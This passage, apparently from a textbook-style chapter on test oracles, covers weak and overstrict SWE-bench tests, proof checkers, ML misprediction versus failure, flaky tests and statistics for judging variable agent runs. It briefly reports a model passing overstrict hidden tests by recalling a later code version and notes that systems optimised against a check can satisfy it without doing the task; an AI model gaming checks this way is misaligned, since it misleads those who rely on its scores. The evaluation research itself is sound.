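The test now expects 4 miles, measures 3 and fails. Correcting the expected values raised the number of faults the tests detected from 12 to 21, out of 46 introduced deliberately, although Canedo had added no assertions. The same three tests caught all eight faults that became visible when Canedo replaced the speed, so these are better understood as one symptom counted eight times.

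Canedo also tried the reverse. A sound test of another part of the simulator kept its own count of seconds. When Canedo made it read the simulator's timer instead, it detected 14 of 19 faults, down from 18. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the source of the expected value caused the difference in faults detected. They also show that using a value from the program does not always make a test miss many more faults. Of six places where Canedo removed such a value, two accounted for 11 of the 12 additional faults detected. All the measurements come from one simulator, and Canedo was responsible for both its code and its tests.

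Tests written by language models can have a similar defect, because the model often infers the expected result from the existing code. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put faults into 145 past changes to three scientific software projects and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the opposite and revealed the fault. Test generators usually discard any test that fails on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault and kept those that passed only on the faulty code. The tests they kept would then fail when a programmer fixed the fault.

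### Tests that accept wrong patches

In SWE-bench, an agent receives the description of a problem in a software project and has to write a patch, a change to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The project's developers wrote them to check one particular repair, so they may be too weak or too strict for a different one. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such problems by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 of these became SWE-bench Verified.

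In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong patches that had passed these tests. They wrote tests for code that the existing ones didn't reach, and created plausible but incorrect patches to see which ones passed. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before the main evaluation and found that new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests, but if similar ones remained, some of the 2,184 rejected patches were correct.

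METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects whether they would accept patches written by AI models. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. The four accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had in fact merged. After a large adjustment for this inconsistency, METR found that they would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches may still have solved the problem, because the maintainers also rejected patches for poor style. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better.

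### Tests that reject correct patches

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, including tests that required unstated implementation details (35.5%) and tests of features the description didn't mention (18.8%). One test for the program pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`. The description didn't mention that name, so a correct patch that gave the function another name would fail.

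METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one task. The two results are compatible. OpenAI counted tasks with flawed tests, and a flawed test wrongly rejects a patch only if an agent writes a correct patch. Most of the models in METR's study were also weaker than those of 2026, so more of their patches would have been wrong under any test. With only 27 tasks, the true share could plausibly be several times higher than 1 in 27.

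An overly strict test can also reward a model for having seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. Scale AI had also taken its tasks from the history of real projects, keeping changes that made new tests go from failing to passing. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Software had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged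 200 to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. In one example cited by The Decoder, the task description asked for a single space, but the hidden test required two.

The company Datacurve measured how often benchmark tests misjudge individual patches. It took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE, and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language-model judge then decided which patches were correct. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, while the rates for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve's website gives 8% and 25% for SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and the judge could have made mistakes.

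The 24% cannot apply to every model and task. If it did, a model that wrote only correct patches would score 76%, but OpenAI reports that the best score had reached 80.3%. The 30 tasks may have been stricter than average, or the best models may have become good at guessing or remembering what the hidden tests require. Correcting a leading model's score with Datacurve's average rates would therefore be misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has since replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

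### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a much stricter oracle called a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean is a widely used proof checker, and AI companies and mathematicians used it to check several of the AI-generated proofs published in autumn 2026. A checked proof can cover infinitely many cases, while a set of unit tests tries a limited number of inputs. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement has been proved. A rejection doesn't show that the statement is false, because another proof may succeed.

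Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, but not whether the statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers correctly, and writes the formal statement "for every input, the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and Lean would accept a valid proof that it does. The statement must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. More generally, a system optimised against a check can satisfy it without doing the intended task.

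Software can easily find some mistakes in formal statements. For example, a claim about all years divisible by 400 but not by 4 is true only because no such years exist. Tools detect such empty claims by changing parts of a statement and checking whether it stays true. Canedo points out that these tools would approve the faulty test of the aircraft's loop, because replacing either side of its comparison with "false" makes the whole statement false. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, although this is usually much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

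### Checking an oracle in practice

A tester can begin by checking that the oracle accepts behaviour known to be good. The reference solution should pass, but its passing doesn't show whether the test is too strict, because the test may have been written to fit that solution. The original developers' patch passes the pylint test, for example. The tester also needs correct solutions that take a different approach, preferably from people who haven't seen the reference.

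The next step is to try behaviour that is known to be bad. Easy first examples are an agent that does nothing and one that claims success without making any changes. Plausible mistakes, such as a patch that fixes only half the problem, are more informative. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both steps to tests written for 619 programming tasks, each with a set of correct patches and a set of incorrect ones. It reports the share of correct patches that the tests accept and the share of incorrect patches that they reject. It also counts the tasks on which the tests reproduce the original problem, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. The two error rates need to be reported separately because an oracle that accepts nearly everything can still have high overall accuracy.

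Prepared examples include only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so people should also review a sample of the oracle's verdicts on real runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes such a review of 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks. For each one, the reviewers decided whether the agent had failed, the oracle's verdict was wrong, the task was broken or the evidence was insufficient. Because they reviewed only recorded failures, they could not estimate how often the oracles had wrongly accepted a run.

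A sample of the oracle's verdicts should include passes as well as failures. Suppose an oracle passes 900 of 1,000 runs, and people check 50 random passes and 50 random failures. If 5 of the passes and 10 of the failures turn out to be wrong, the tester can estimate that 90 of the 900 passes and 20 of the 100 failures are wrong. The estimated success rate is then 83% (900 − 90 + 20 = 830 runs), compared with the 90% the oracle reported.

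## When is a wrong output a failure?

A reliable oracle can establish that an output is wrong, but people may still disagree about whether the system has failed. Suppose a carmaker requires its pedestrian detector, a model that finds people in camera images, to detect at least 99% of the people in a large test set. The detector passes with 99.2%. One rainy evening, it misses a woman crossing the road under an umbrella. This is a misprediction, but whether it is also a failure depends on what the requirements are and which part of the car they apply to.

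### What the requirement demands

Zhang and colleagues define a machine-learning bug as any imperfection in the data, the learning program or the framework that causes "a discordance between the existing and the required conditions". They also call the discordance itself a bug, so the word covers both the fault and the failure. The required conditions can include robustness or privacy as well as correctness.

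If the carmaker required the detector to find every pedestrian, missing the woman is a discordance. If it required 99% and the detector meets that rate, there is no bug. Under this definition, whether the same miss counts as a bug depends on the requirement, and writing the requirement is the difficult part.

The definition is easier to apply when programmers can point to something they need to repair. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) used a similar one to sort 386 issue reports from 40 open-source projects. Nearly half of the real problems affected a machine-learning component. These included a problem in the logs of a training run and a server fault that interfered with learning. The paper concludes that machine-learning components are more error-prone than others, but their share of the bugs can't show this unless we also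 know their share of the code. Its list of machine-learning failures includes crashes, hangs, corrupted data and bad performance. Only bad performance could describe the missed pedestrian, and someone has to decide how bad performance must be to count as a failure.

### Accepting some errors

In ordinary software, a single wrong result is a bug even if the developers decide not to fix it. Kästner (2025) argues in *Machine Learning in Production* that this standard doesn't suit learned models. Nobody has a specification that gives the right output for every image, so one wrong prediction is no reason to reject a model. Kästner advises against the term "model bug" and recommends asking whether a model is good enough for its purpose.

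Kästner compares machine learning to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what users need and writing it down as a specification. Verification checks a program against its specification, while validation checks whether the specification meets users' needs. A function that computes the next date in the Gregorian calendar can pass every verification test and still be useless to a customer who needs the Hebrew calendar. A learning program infers rules from examples, much as an analyst infers requirements from interviews, so one can treat the learned model as a specification that needs validation.

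On this view, neither the missed woman nor the 99.2% score is enough on its own to show whether the detector is a success or a failure. Even a useless model can score highly. If 1 in 2,000 people screened has cancer, a model that always answers "no cancer" is right 99.95% of the time and finds no cases.

The errors may also be concentrated in one group of people. *Planning for Mistakes*, another chapter of the book, describes a train's obstacle detector that has an average accuracy of 99.99% but consistently misses wheelchair users. Suppose the carmaker's test set contains 10,000 people, 50 of them in wheelchairs. A detector could miss all 50, plus 50 other people, and still meet the 99% requirement.

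A similar problem arises with successive images of one person. If the woman is in view for two seconds, a camera that takes 30 images per second records her 60 times. A 1% chance of missing her in each image would hardly matter if the errors were independent. But the 60 images are very similar, so a detector that misses her in one may miss her in all of them.

The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that errors are harder to count in models that generate text or images. For example, a team has to define a satisfactory summary before it can require 99% of summaries to be satisfactory.

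### The detector and the car

A pedestrian detector is only one part of a car, and pedestrians' safety depends on the whole car. In *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024) argue that current practice concentrates on model performance and often neglects the requirements of the surrounding system, which leads to failures when teams integrate, deploy and operate the model. For example, a detector might correctly find a pedestrian but take so long that the car can no longer stop in time.

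A system can also be safe even if its model is unreliable. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of driverless trains. They run on fenced tracks, the platform doors open only when a train is in the station, and pressure sensors keep the train's doors from trapping passengers even if the vision model fails. Similarly, a car's radar might register the woman when the camera's detector has missed her, so that the car does what it should despite the detector's error.

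A second sensor helps less if it tends to miss the same people as the first. Suppose the camera system misses 1% of people and the radar misses 2%. If their errors are independent, 0.02% of people, or 2 in 10,000, are missed by both. If the radar misses half of the people that the camera system misses, perhaps because parked cars partly hide them, 0.5% of people, or 50 in 10,000, are missed by both.

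It is more useful to give a self-driving car its own requirement, such as braking for anyone in its path, and to count any breach as a failure, whether or not someone is hurt. Some would count only harm as failure, but harm depends partly on luck. If both of the car's sensors miss a pedestrian and she jumps out of the way, the car has behaved exactly as it would have in a fatal accident, but an engineer who recorded only injuries would learn nothing from it.

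### Hazards when nothing is broken

In the automotive industry, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by functional insufficiency, which means that every part works as designed but the intended function, or its specification, is not good enough for some situation the car may meet.

A mechanic who examined the car after it failed to detect the woman might find no defect. The camera works, the code does what its programmers intended and the detector meets its requirement. The hazard comes from the detector's limited ability to recognise people under umbrellas in the rain. Engineers can reduce the risk by adding umbrellas to the training data, fitting another sensor or preventing the car from driving itself in heavy rain.

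The requirement may also be insufficient. If it allows the car's detector to miss every wheelchair user, the detector can meet it and still be dangerous.

### Comparing the detector with a person

A tester can also use human performance as the standard. A pedestrian detector then fails if it misses someone whom a competent driver would have seen in the same images, whatever its overall score. Missing a child completely hidden behind a van is not a failure. With this standard, testers don't have to list every situation in advance, because they can show images to people and record what those people see.

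A pedestrian detector can pass or fail depending on whether testers compare it with competent drivers case by case or by total misses. Suppose that among 10,000 pedestrians, the drivers would miss 200 and the detector misses 100, including 80 whom the drivers would have seen. The detector misses half as many people as the drivers, but judged case by case, it has failed 80 times. A regulator concerned with the number of accidents might approve it, though the family of one of those 80 people would probably disagree.

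Testers also have to choose the viewing conditions for the human standard. Someone who studies a still image for a minute will find more people in it than a driver who glances at the road. The human standard is also too low for a car with an infrared camera, which can show people at night that no driver would see.

### Who answers for an expected error?

Treating some errors as normal can make it harder to hold anyone responsible for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) develops a warning that Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, published in 1996. She feared that developers would avoid blame by presenting bugs as an inevitable hazard of software. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because errors are part of a statistical method.

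Cooper and colleagues take the example of a tumour detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can tell every patient it harms that they had expected 6% of its answers to be wrong. But people chose the data and the model and decided that 94% was enough. Developers can also switch between two excuses. If a patient does not accept that an error fell within the expected rate, the developers can call it a bug, and if the patient rejects that too, they can go back to the expected rate.

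One reply is that developers can specify in advance which errors count as failures. The carmaker could require the detector to find 99% of people overall and 99% of wheelchair users, and not to miss anyone within braking distance for more than half a second. If the detector then missed the woman for two seconds at close range, that would be a failure even though its overall score was 99.2%. A requirement for a statistical model can therefore apply to a single event, and the carmaker could not afterwards call the miss expected.

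This reply answers only part of the objection. Cooper and colleagues value standards of care as a baseline for judging departures from expected behaviour, but add that such standards do not guarantee accountability. A developer who has met a threshold can also use it as an excuse not to answer for the remaining errors. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms, meaning that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm compensates the victim without proof of fault. The woman could then receive compensation even if nobody agreed that the detector had failed.

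Writing good thresholds is also difficult. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a framework for the task because engineers still lack a systematic process for working out what machine-learning systems should do. Thresholds also need revising as tools improve, because an error that once seemed inevitable can become a sign of negligence.

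### Errors that no model could avoid

Some errors are inevitable because the input does not determine the answer. Suppose that in rain and poor light, a person and a litter bin can look like the same dark smudge. Of 100 identical images, 30 show a person and 70 show a bin. A model that has only the image will give the same answer each time. It makes 30 errors if it answers "bin" and 70 if it answers "person", so its error rate on these images cannot be lower than 30%.

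In general, the lowest error rate that any model can achieve on an input *x* is

1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*)

where *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* is the right answer for that input, and the maximum is over all possible answers. Statisticians call the average of this quantity over all inputs the Bayes error.

An unavoidable error need not lead to an accident. Suppose a car's model can't distinguish 30 people from 70 bins in its camera images. A model that minimises errors will label every image "bin" and miss all 30 people. Labelling every image "person" causes 70 false alarms but misses nobody, and the car can slow down each time. If missing a person is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm (70/30), the second model is better even though it makes more errors.

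The lower limit also applies only to a given input. An infrared camera could distinguish a warm person from a cold bin, so the engineers who chose an ordinary camera share responsibility for the result. In practice it is hard to prove that an error was unavoidable. Images seldom repeat exactly, so nobody can count the answers as in this example. A later model may also find a difference between images that look the same to people.

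### Invalid test images

Software that generates test images can produce inputs that no model should be expected to handle. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines five tools that alter images or create new ones until a classifier gives an unexpected answer. An ordinary program can reject an invalid input, such as a negative number given to a square-root function, but an animal classifier will name an animal even if the picture shows a car.

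Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the labels used in the task. The input doesn't have to be realistic, since people can recognise a dog in a heavily edited photograph. This definition is useful for filtering artificial images but too narrow for real ones, because it would exclude a genuine photograph of the dark smudge, which a car might well encounter.

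The tools started from images of the digit 5, either handwritten or on house numbers, and from ImageNet photographs of pizza. Each tool produced 100 images for each of the two digit tasks and 20 for ImageNet, although one tool could not handle ImageNet. Two automated validators checked the images by measuring how well a network trained on the original data could reconstruct them. In addition, 220 crowd workers classified the images, two people to each image. These are the average results across the tools, and the human figures exclude images on which the two people disagreed about validity:

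| Images | Valid according to software | Valid according to people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 78% | 96% | 79% |
| House numbers | 75% | 81% | 38% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 88% | 93% |

A valid image is still a bad test if its correct label has changed. People judged 90% of the house numbers from the tool Sinvad to be valid, but only 9% of those still looked like a 5, the original label. When the label changes, the classifier's output may be correct even though it fails the test, as with the 6 that became a 9 when rotated. Of Sinvad's 100 house numbers, at most about six were confirmed misclassifications.

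The validators matched the human verdicts in 78% of cases on average, which Riccio and Tonella consider a good match. However, people found most of the images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have matched them in about 88% of cases. Neither validator rejected any of the 25 handwritten digits and ImageNet pictures that people rejected.

Later tools use newer image generators. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a tool that changes driving scenes. Its automated validator wrongly accepted 3% of images and wrongly discarded 18% of valid ones. Discarding valid images wastes effort, but keeping invalid ones does more damage to a test.

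*DILLEMA* (2025) reports that people correctly classified 99.7% of a random sample of 300 altered images, but judged only 82.7% valid among those that the model under test had misclassified. Spoiled images are more likely than good ones to produce wrong answers, so a drop like this is expected. Testers should therefore check validity among the apparent failures, since a random sample of all generated images will make a tool look better than it is. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, researchers most often measure such tools by counting the error-revealing inputs they produce within a fixed budget. Unless someone removes the invalid images, a tool can improve its score by producing more of them.

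### How many faults do a thousand mispredictions show?

Even if every misprediction is genuine, the number of mispredictions can be a poor measure of the number of underlying problems. A leap-year function without the century rule gives wrong answers for 1900, 2100, 2200 and many other years, all because of one missing condition. Similarly, if a detector's training data contained no wheelchair users, a test set with 1,000 photographs of them might produce 1,000 mispredictions with one cause. Another test set might reveal more problems with only 40 mispredictions, if those involved umbrellas, children, cyclists and people carrying boxes.

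In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) compared test sets by the number of faults they reveal, in order to judge neuron coverage and several measures of how varied a test set is. They found the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks, so they estimated the number indirectly. Software groups the mispredicted images by visual features, such as shapes and colours, and by how the model got them wrong. Each group counts as one fault, on the assumption that the model fails on similar images for similar reasons. In the carmaker's tests, people under umbrellas whom the detector took for road signs might form one group, and wheelchair users whom it overlooked another.

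This is a better basis for comparison than the raw number of mispredictions, but each group may not correspond to a fault. The outputs in a group are wrong in similar ways, and similar errors can have different causes. The detector may miss one person under an umbrella because the training data had too few umbrellas, and another because water on the lens blurred the image. One cause can also produce very different errors, as when a fault in the image-resizing code affects every kind of pedestrian. Some groups may involve no fault in the model, for example if they consist of wrongly labelled images or indistinguishable smudges.

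The number of groups also depends on how finely the software divides the images. Suppose test set A reveals errors on wheelchair users by day, at dusk and from behind, while test set B reveals errors on wheelchair users by day and on cyclists. If all wheelchair users form one group, A counts as revealing one fault and B two. If the software separates them by lighting and angle, A counts as revealing three and B still two, so the ranking reverses.

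Developers can test whether the errors in a group have a common cause by trying to fix them. Suppose they add photographs of umbrellas to the training data and retrain the detector. If it then makes far fewer errors in that group but about as many as before in the others, the errors in the group probably had a common cause. Even then, the missing photographs may not be the only thing that could be called the fault, because a better camera might have prevented the same errors.

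## When does a result that varies from run to run count as a failure?

A pedestrian detector that misses someone in an image will normally miss that person again when given the same image. Agents built on language models are less predictable. Suppose a hotel uses an agent to handle cancellations, and a tester sends it the same request ten times. In nine runs the agent cancels the booking without a fee, as the hotel's rules require, and in one run it charges the guest for a night. That run is a failure, but whether the agent fails the test depends on how often it makes this mistake and how often the hotel can tolerate it.

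### Where the variation comes from

Some variation comes from training. Developers usually give a network random initial settings and show it the training examples in random order. A starting number called the seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so the same code and data with two different seeds produce two different models. Each model may still give the same answer every time it receives the same input.

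A language model's output can also vary from run to run, because the model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input always produces the same output.

In practice it can still change, because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep more digits but still round, and a busy server may group users' requests differently each time and so add the same numbers in a different order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can determine which one is chosen. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most commercial services either don't let users set a seed or don't guarantee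 the same output when they do.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' scores vary from run to run. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the model's recommended temperature. Each of these 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation, and it made one agent, DeepSWE-preview, much worse, lowering the share of tasks it solved from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who sets the temperature to zero to get repeatable results may therefore be testing a different agent from the one people use, and the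 results still won't be fully repeatable.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a task in Django, a framework for building websites. It then wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked only in the file where it assumed the code would be, and inserted its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task. Two runs can't prove that the verb made the difference, since later steps could also have diverged by chance, but they show that runs can end very differently after an almost identical start.

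The model itself can change too. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) imagines an agent that sends 93% of customers' requests to the right department on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has replaced the model without telling anyone. Dobslaw and colleagues treat any change of model, setting or prompt as creating a new system under test, so on their view the tester shouldn't combine Monday's runs with Wednesday's.

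Finally, the agent's environment varies. A website may load slowly, or a simulated customer may phrase a request differently. One run can also affect the next. For example, if the hotel's agent has already cancelled the booking, a second run finds nothing to cancel. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes such effects between runs from ordinary randomness, in which the probability of passing stays about the same. It recommends starting every run from exactly the same state. The calculations below assume that the tester has done so, because they require independent runs with the same probability of passing.

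### Flaky tests in machine-learning projects

Flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same version of the code, are a small minority in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) examined 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects, using 400 reruns, and found that 7,571 were flaky, just under 1%.

*Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications* (Dutta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) examined 345 projects that depended on four popular machine-learning and statistical tools, and found 75 reports or code changes about flaky tests in 20 of them. In 45 of these, the cause was randomness in the algorithm. One test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20, which an unlucky training run could miss.

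Developers most often responded by loosening a threshold (15 cases). In one project, a classifier's accuracy on deliberately distorted images had to stay below 6%, and the developers raised the limit to 7% because the result occasionally exceeded it. This stops the false alarms, but the test may then miss a small real change.

In 12 cases, developers fixed the random seed. One of these tests then required the result of a short training run to match an expected value to 17 digits. Fixing the seed made the test repeatable, but the test now covers only one sequence of random numbers, and a harmless change in the order of the calculations could make it fail.

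In another ten cases, developers marked the test as flaky so that the testing tool would rerun it after a failure. If a real fault makes a test fail in 30% of runs, a single rerun lets the program pass 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). In nine cases a real fault did cause the intermittent failures, and developers repaired the program itself. One of these programs sometimes crashed because it couldn't handle an undefined value in its calculations.

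Dutta and colleagues then built a tool, FLASH, that reruns a test with different seeds and records the number the test compares with its threshold. It stops when the distribution of these numbers seems to have settled. The numbers can reveal more than a count of passes. If the threshold is 7% and thirty runs give values spread evenly up to 6.9%, every run has passed, but one will probably fail soon. FLASH found 11 previously unreported flaky tests, and developers confirmed 10 of them.

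### Judging one run and judging many

Most of these developers treated variation as a nuisance. With a language-model agent, variation is part of the behaviour that users see, so a tester has to measure it. Dobslaw and colleagues distinguish an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs under the same conditions. The three testing tools they examined could average results over a dataset but had no way to combine results from repeated runs of the same input.

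How to combine the verdicts depends on the requirement. If a reply must be in JSON format so that another program can read it, Dobslaw and colleagues would pass the system only if every run follows the format. A politeness requirement could be met if most runs are polite. This difference makes sense because one curt reply does little harm, but one malformed reply may stop the other program from working.

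However, "no run may break the rule" means little unless it specifies the number of runs, because the same agent is more likely to fail when it is tested more times. An agent that gets the format wrong 1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through ten runs without a mistake, but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

A requirement about the underlying probability avoids this problem. The tester chooses a threshold θ and asks whether

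*P*(the run is acceptable) ≥ θ

For politeness θ might be 80%, and for the format rule 99%. *ProbTest* (2025), a method for testing programs that use random numbers, requires the tester to specify how often an assertion may fail and what risk of a wrong verdict is acceptable. Suppose the format may be wrong in at most 1% of replies, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that exceeds this limit. Then 299 runs without a violation are enough, because a system with a 1% violation rate would pass all 299 only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹). No number of successful runs can confirm a θ of 100%.

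### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Suppose the hotel requires its agent to handle a cancellation correctly at least 90% of the time, and the agent succeeds in 17 of 20 runs. The observed rate of 85% is below the requirement, but an agent with a true rate of exactly 90% would succeed in 17 or fewer of 20 runs about a third of the time. A much worse agent could also produce this result.

Bhardwaj therefore allows three verdicts, based on a 95% confidence interval. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. If the whole range is at or above θ, the agent passes. If the whole range is below θ, it fails. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. The Wilson interval, which Bhardwaj uses, runs between the two values of

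[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of runs, *p̂* is the share that passed and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With θ at 90%, some possible results are:

| Successful runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 64% to 95% | Inconclusive |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | Inconclusive |
| 170 of 200 | 79% to 89% | Fail |
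| 189 of 200 | 90% to 97% | Pass |

Even 20 successes in 20 runs don't establish a rate of 90%. A team needs at least 35 runs to pass, and with exactly 35, every run must succeed. The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives a range from 100% to 100% for 20 successes in 20 runs, which is too narrow.

If the agent's true success rate is exactly 90%, about 95% of tests will be inconclusive, however many runs they include. If it is 92%, the team needs roughly 2,200 runs for a 90% chance of a pass. The hotel must still decide whether to use the agent, so somebody has to say in advance what happens after an inconclusive result. Putting the agent into service unless it fails lets a team get it approved by testing very little, whereas requiring a pass gives the developers a reason to do more runs.

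### Has a new version become worse?

Teams often want to know whether a change has made the agent worse, which they call a regression. Suppose the old version succeeds 90% of the time and the team wants to notice a fall to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants a 90% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call the power of the test. If the team already knows the old rate from a great many earlier runs, the new version needs about

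(1.645√(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282√(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 101 runs

The values 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. If the team has to estimate both rates, each version needs about

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs

The second test takes more than four times as many runs in total. Reusing old results takes fewer runs, but if a website the agent depends on has changed since then, the team can't tell whether the agent or the website caused the fall. Running both versions side by side avoids this problem if the old model is still available.

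Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 4,200 runs of each version. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so even 100 runs of each of 50 test scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

Bhardwaj's rule detects fewer regressions than these calculations suggest. It reports a failure only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the fall the team wants to detect. If the true fall is exactly 10 points, chance makes the observed fall smaller than 10 points about half the time, so the rule's power is about 50% instead of 90%. A team could avoid this by requiring a smaller observed fall than the one it wants to detect reliably.

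Testers can save money by using more of the information in each run, such as which tools the agent called and in what order. In Bhardwaj's experiments, comparing such records had 86% power to detect changes that pass or fail results had no power to detect. A change in behaviour is not necessarily a deterioration, though, since an agent may reach the same correct result by different steps.

### Stopping early and running many tests

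A team can also save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stopping once it gives the desired answer is unreliable, because each check is another chance to be misled. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, accounts for the repeated checks. To distinguish a 90% success rate from an 80% one with the error rates above, the tester keeps a score that starts at zero. Each success lowers it by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693. Each step is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at 80% divided by its probability at 90%. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 or below and fails if it rises to 2.89 or above, so 20 straight successes or five straight failures from the start end the test.

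On average this takes about 54 runs if the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with 101 for the fixed test. If the true rate lies between the two, the average is closer to 80 runs, and a test can by chance last much longer than 101.

The number of tests matters as well as the number of runs. If a team has 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one will raise a false alarm

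1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

of the time. A team that investigates every alarm will soon learn to ignore them. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Bhardwaj recommends, keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole set below a chosen limit. For each test, the tester calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed. For 50 tests and a limit of 5%, the smallest *p*-value must be no more than 0.05/50, or 0.1%, before the tester reports a regression. The next smallest must be no more than 0.05/49, and so on until one is too large. The stricter limit has a price: detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at 0.1% instead of 5% takes about 207 runs instead of 101.

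Bhardwaj proposes that a set of tests should pass only when every test in it passes, which creates the opposite problem. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 50 tests, it will pass all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Nearly every release of a good agent would then result in an inconclusive verdict or a false alarm.

### Success in every run or in any run

A hotel guest wants the agent to get the cancellation right the first time. A mathematician who asks for a proof may be content if one attempt in eight succeeds. Researchers have a measure for each of these needs. pass^*k* is the probability that all of *k* runs succeed, and pass@*k* is the probability that at least one does. If every run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

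pass^*k* = *pᵏ* and pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

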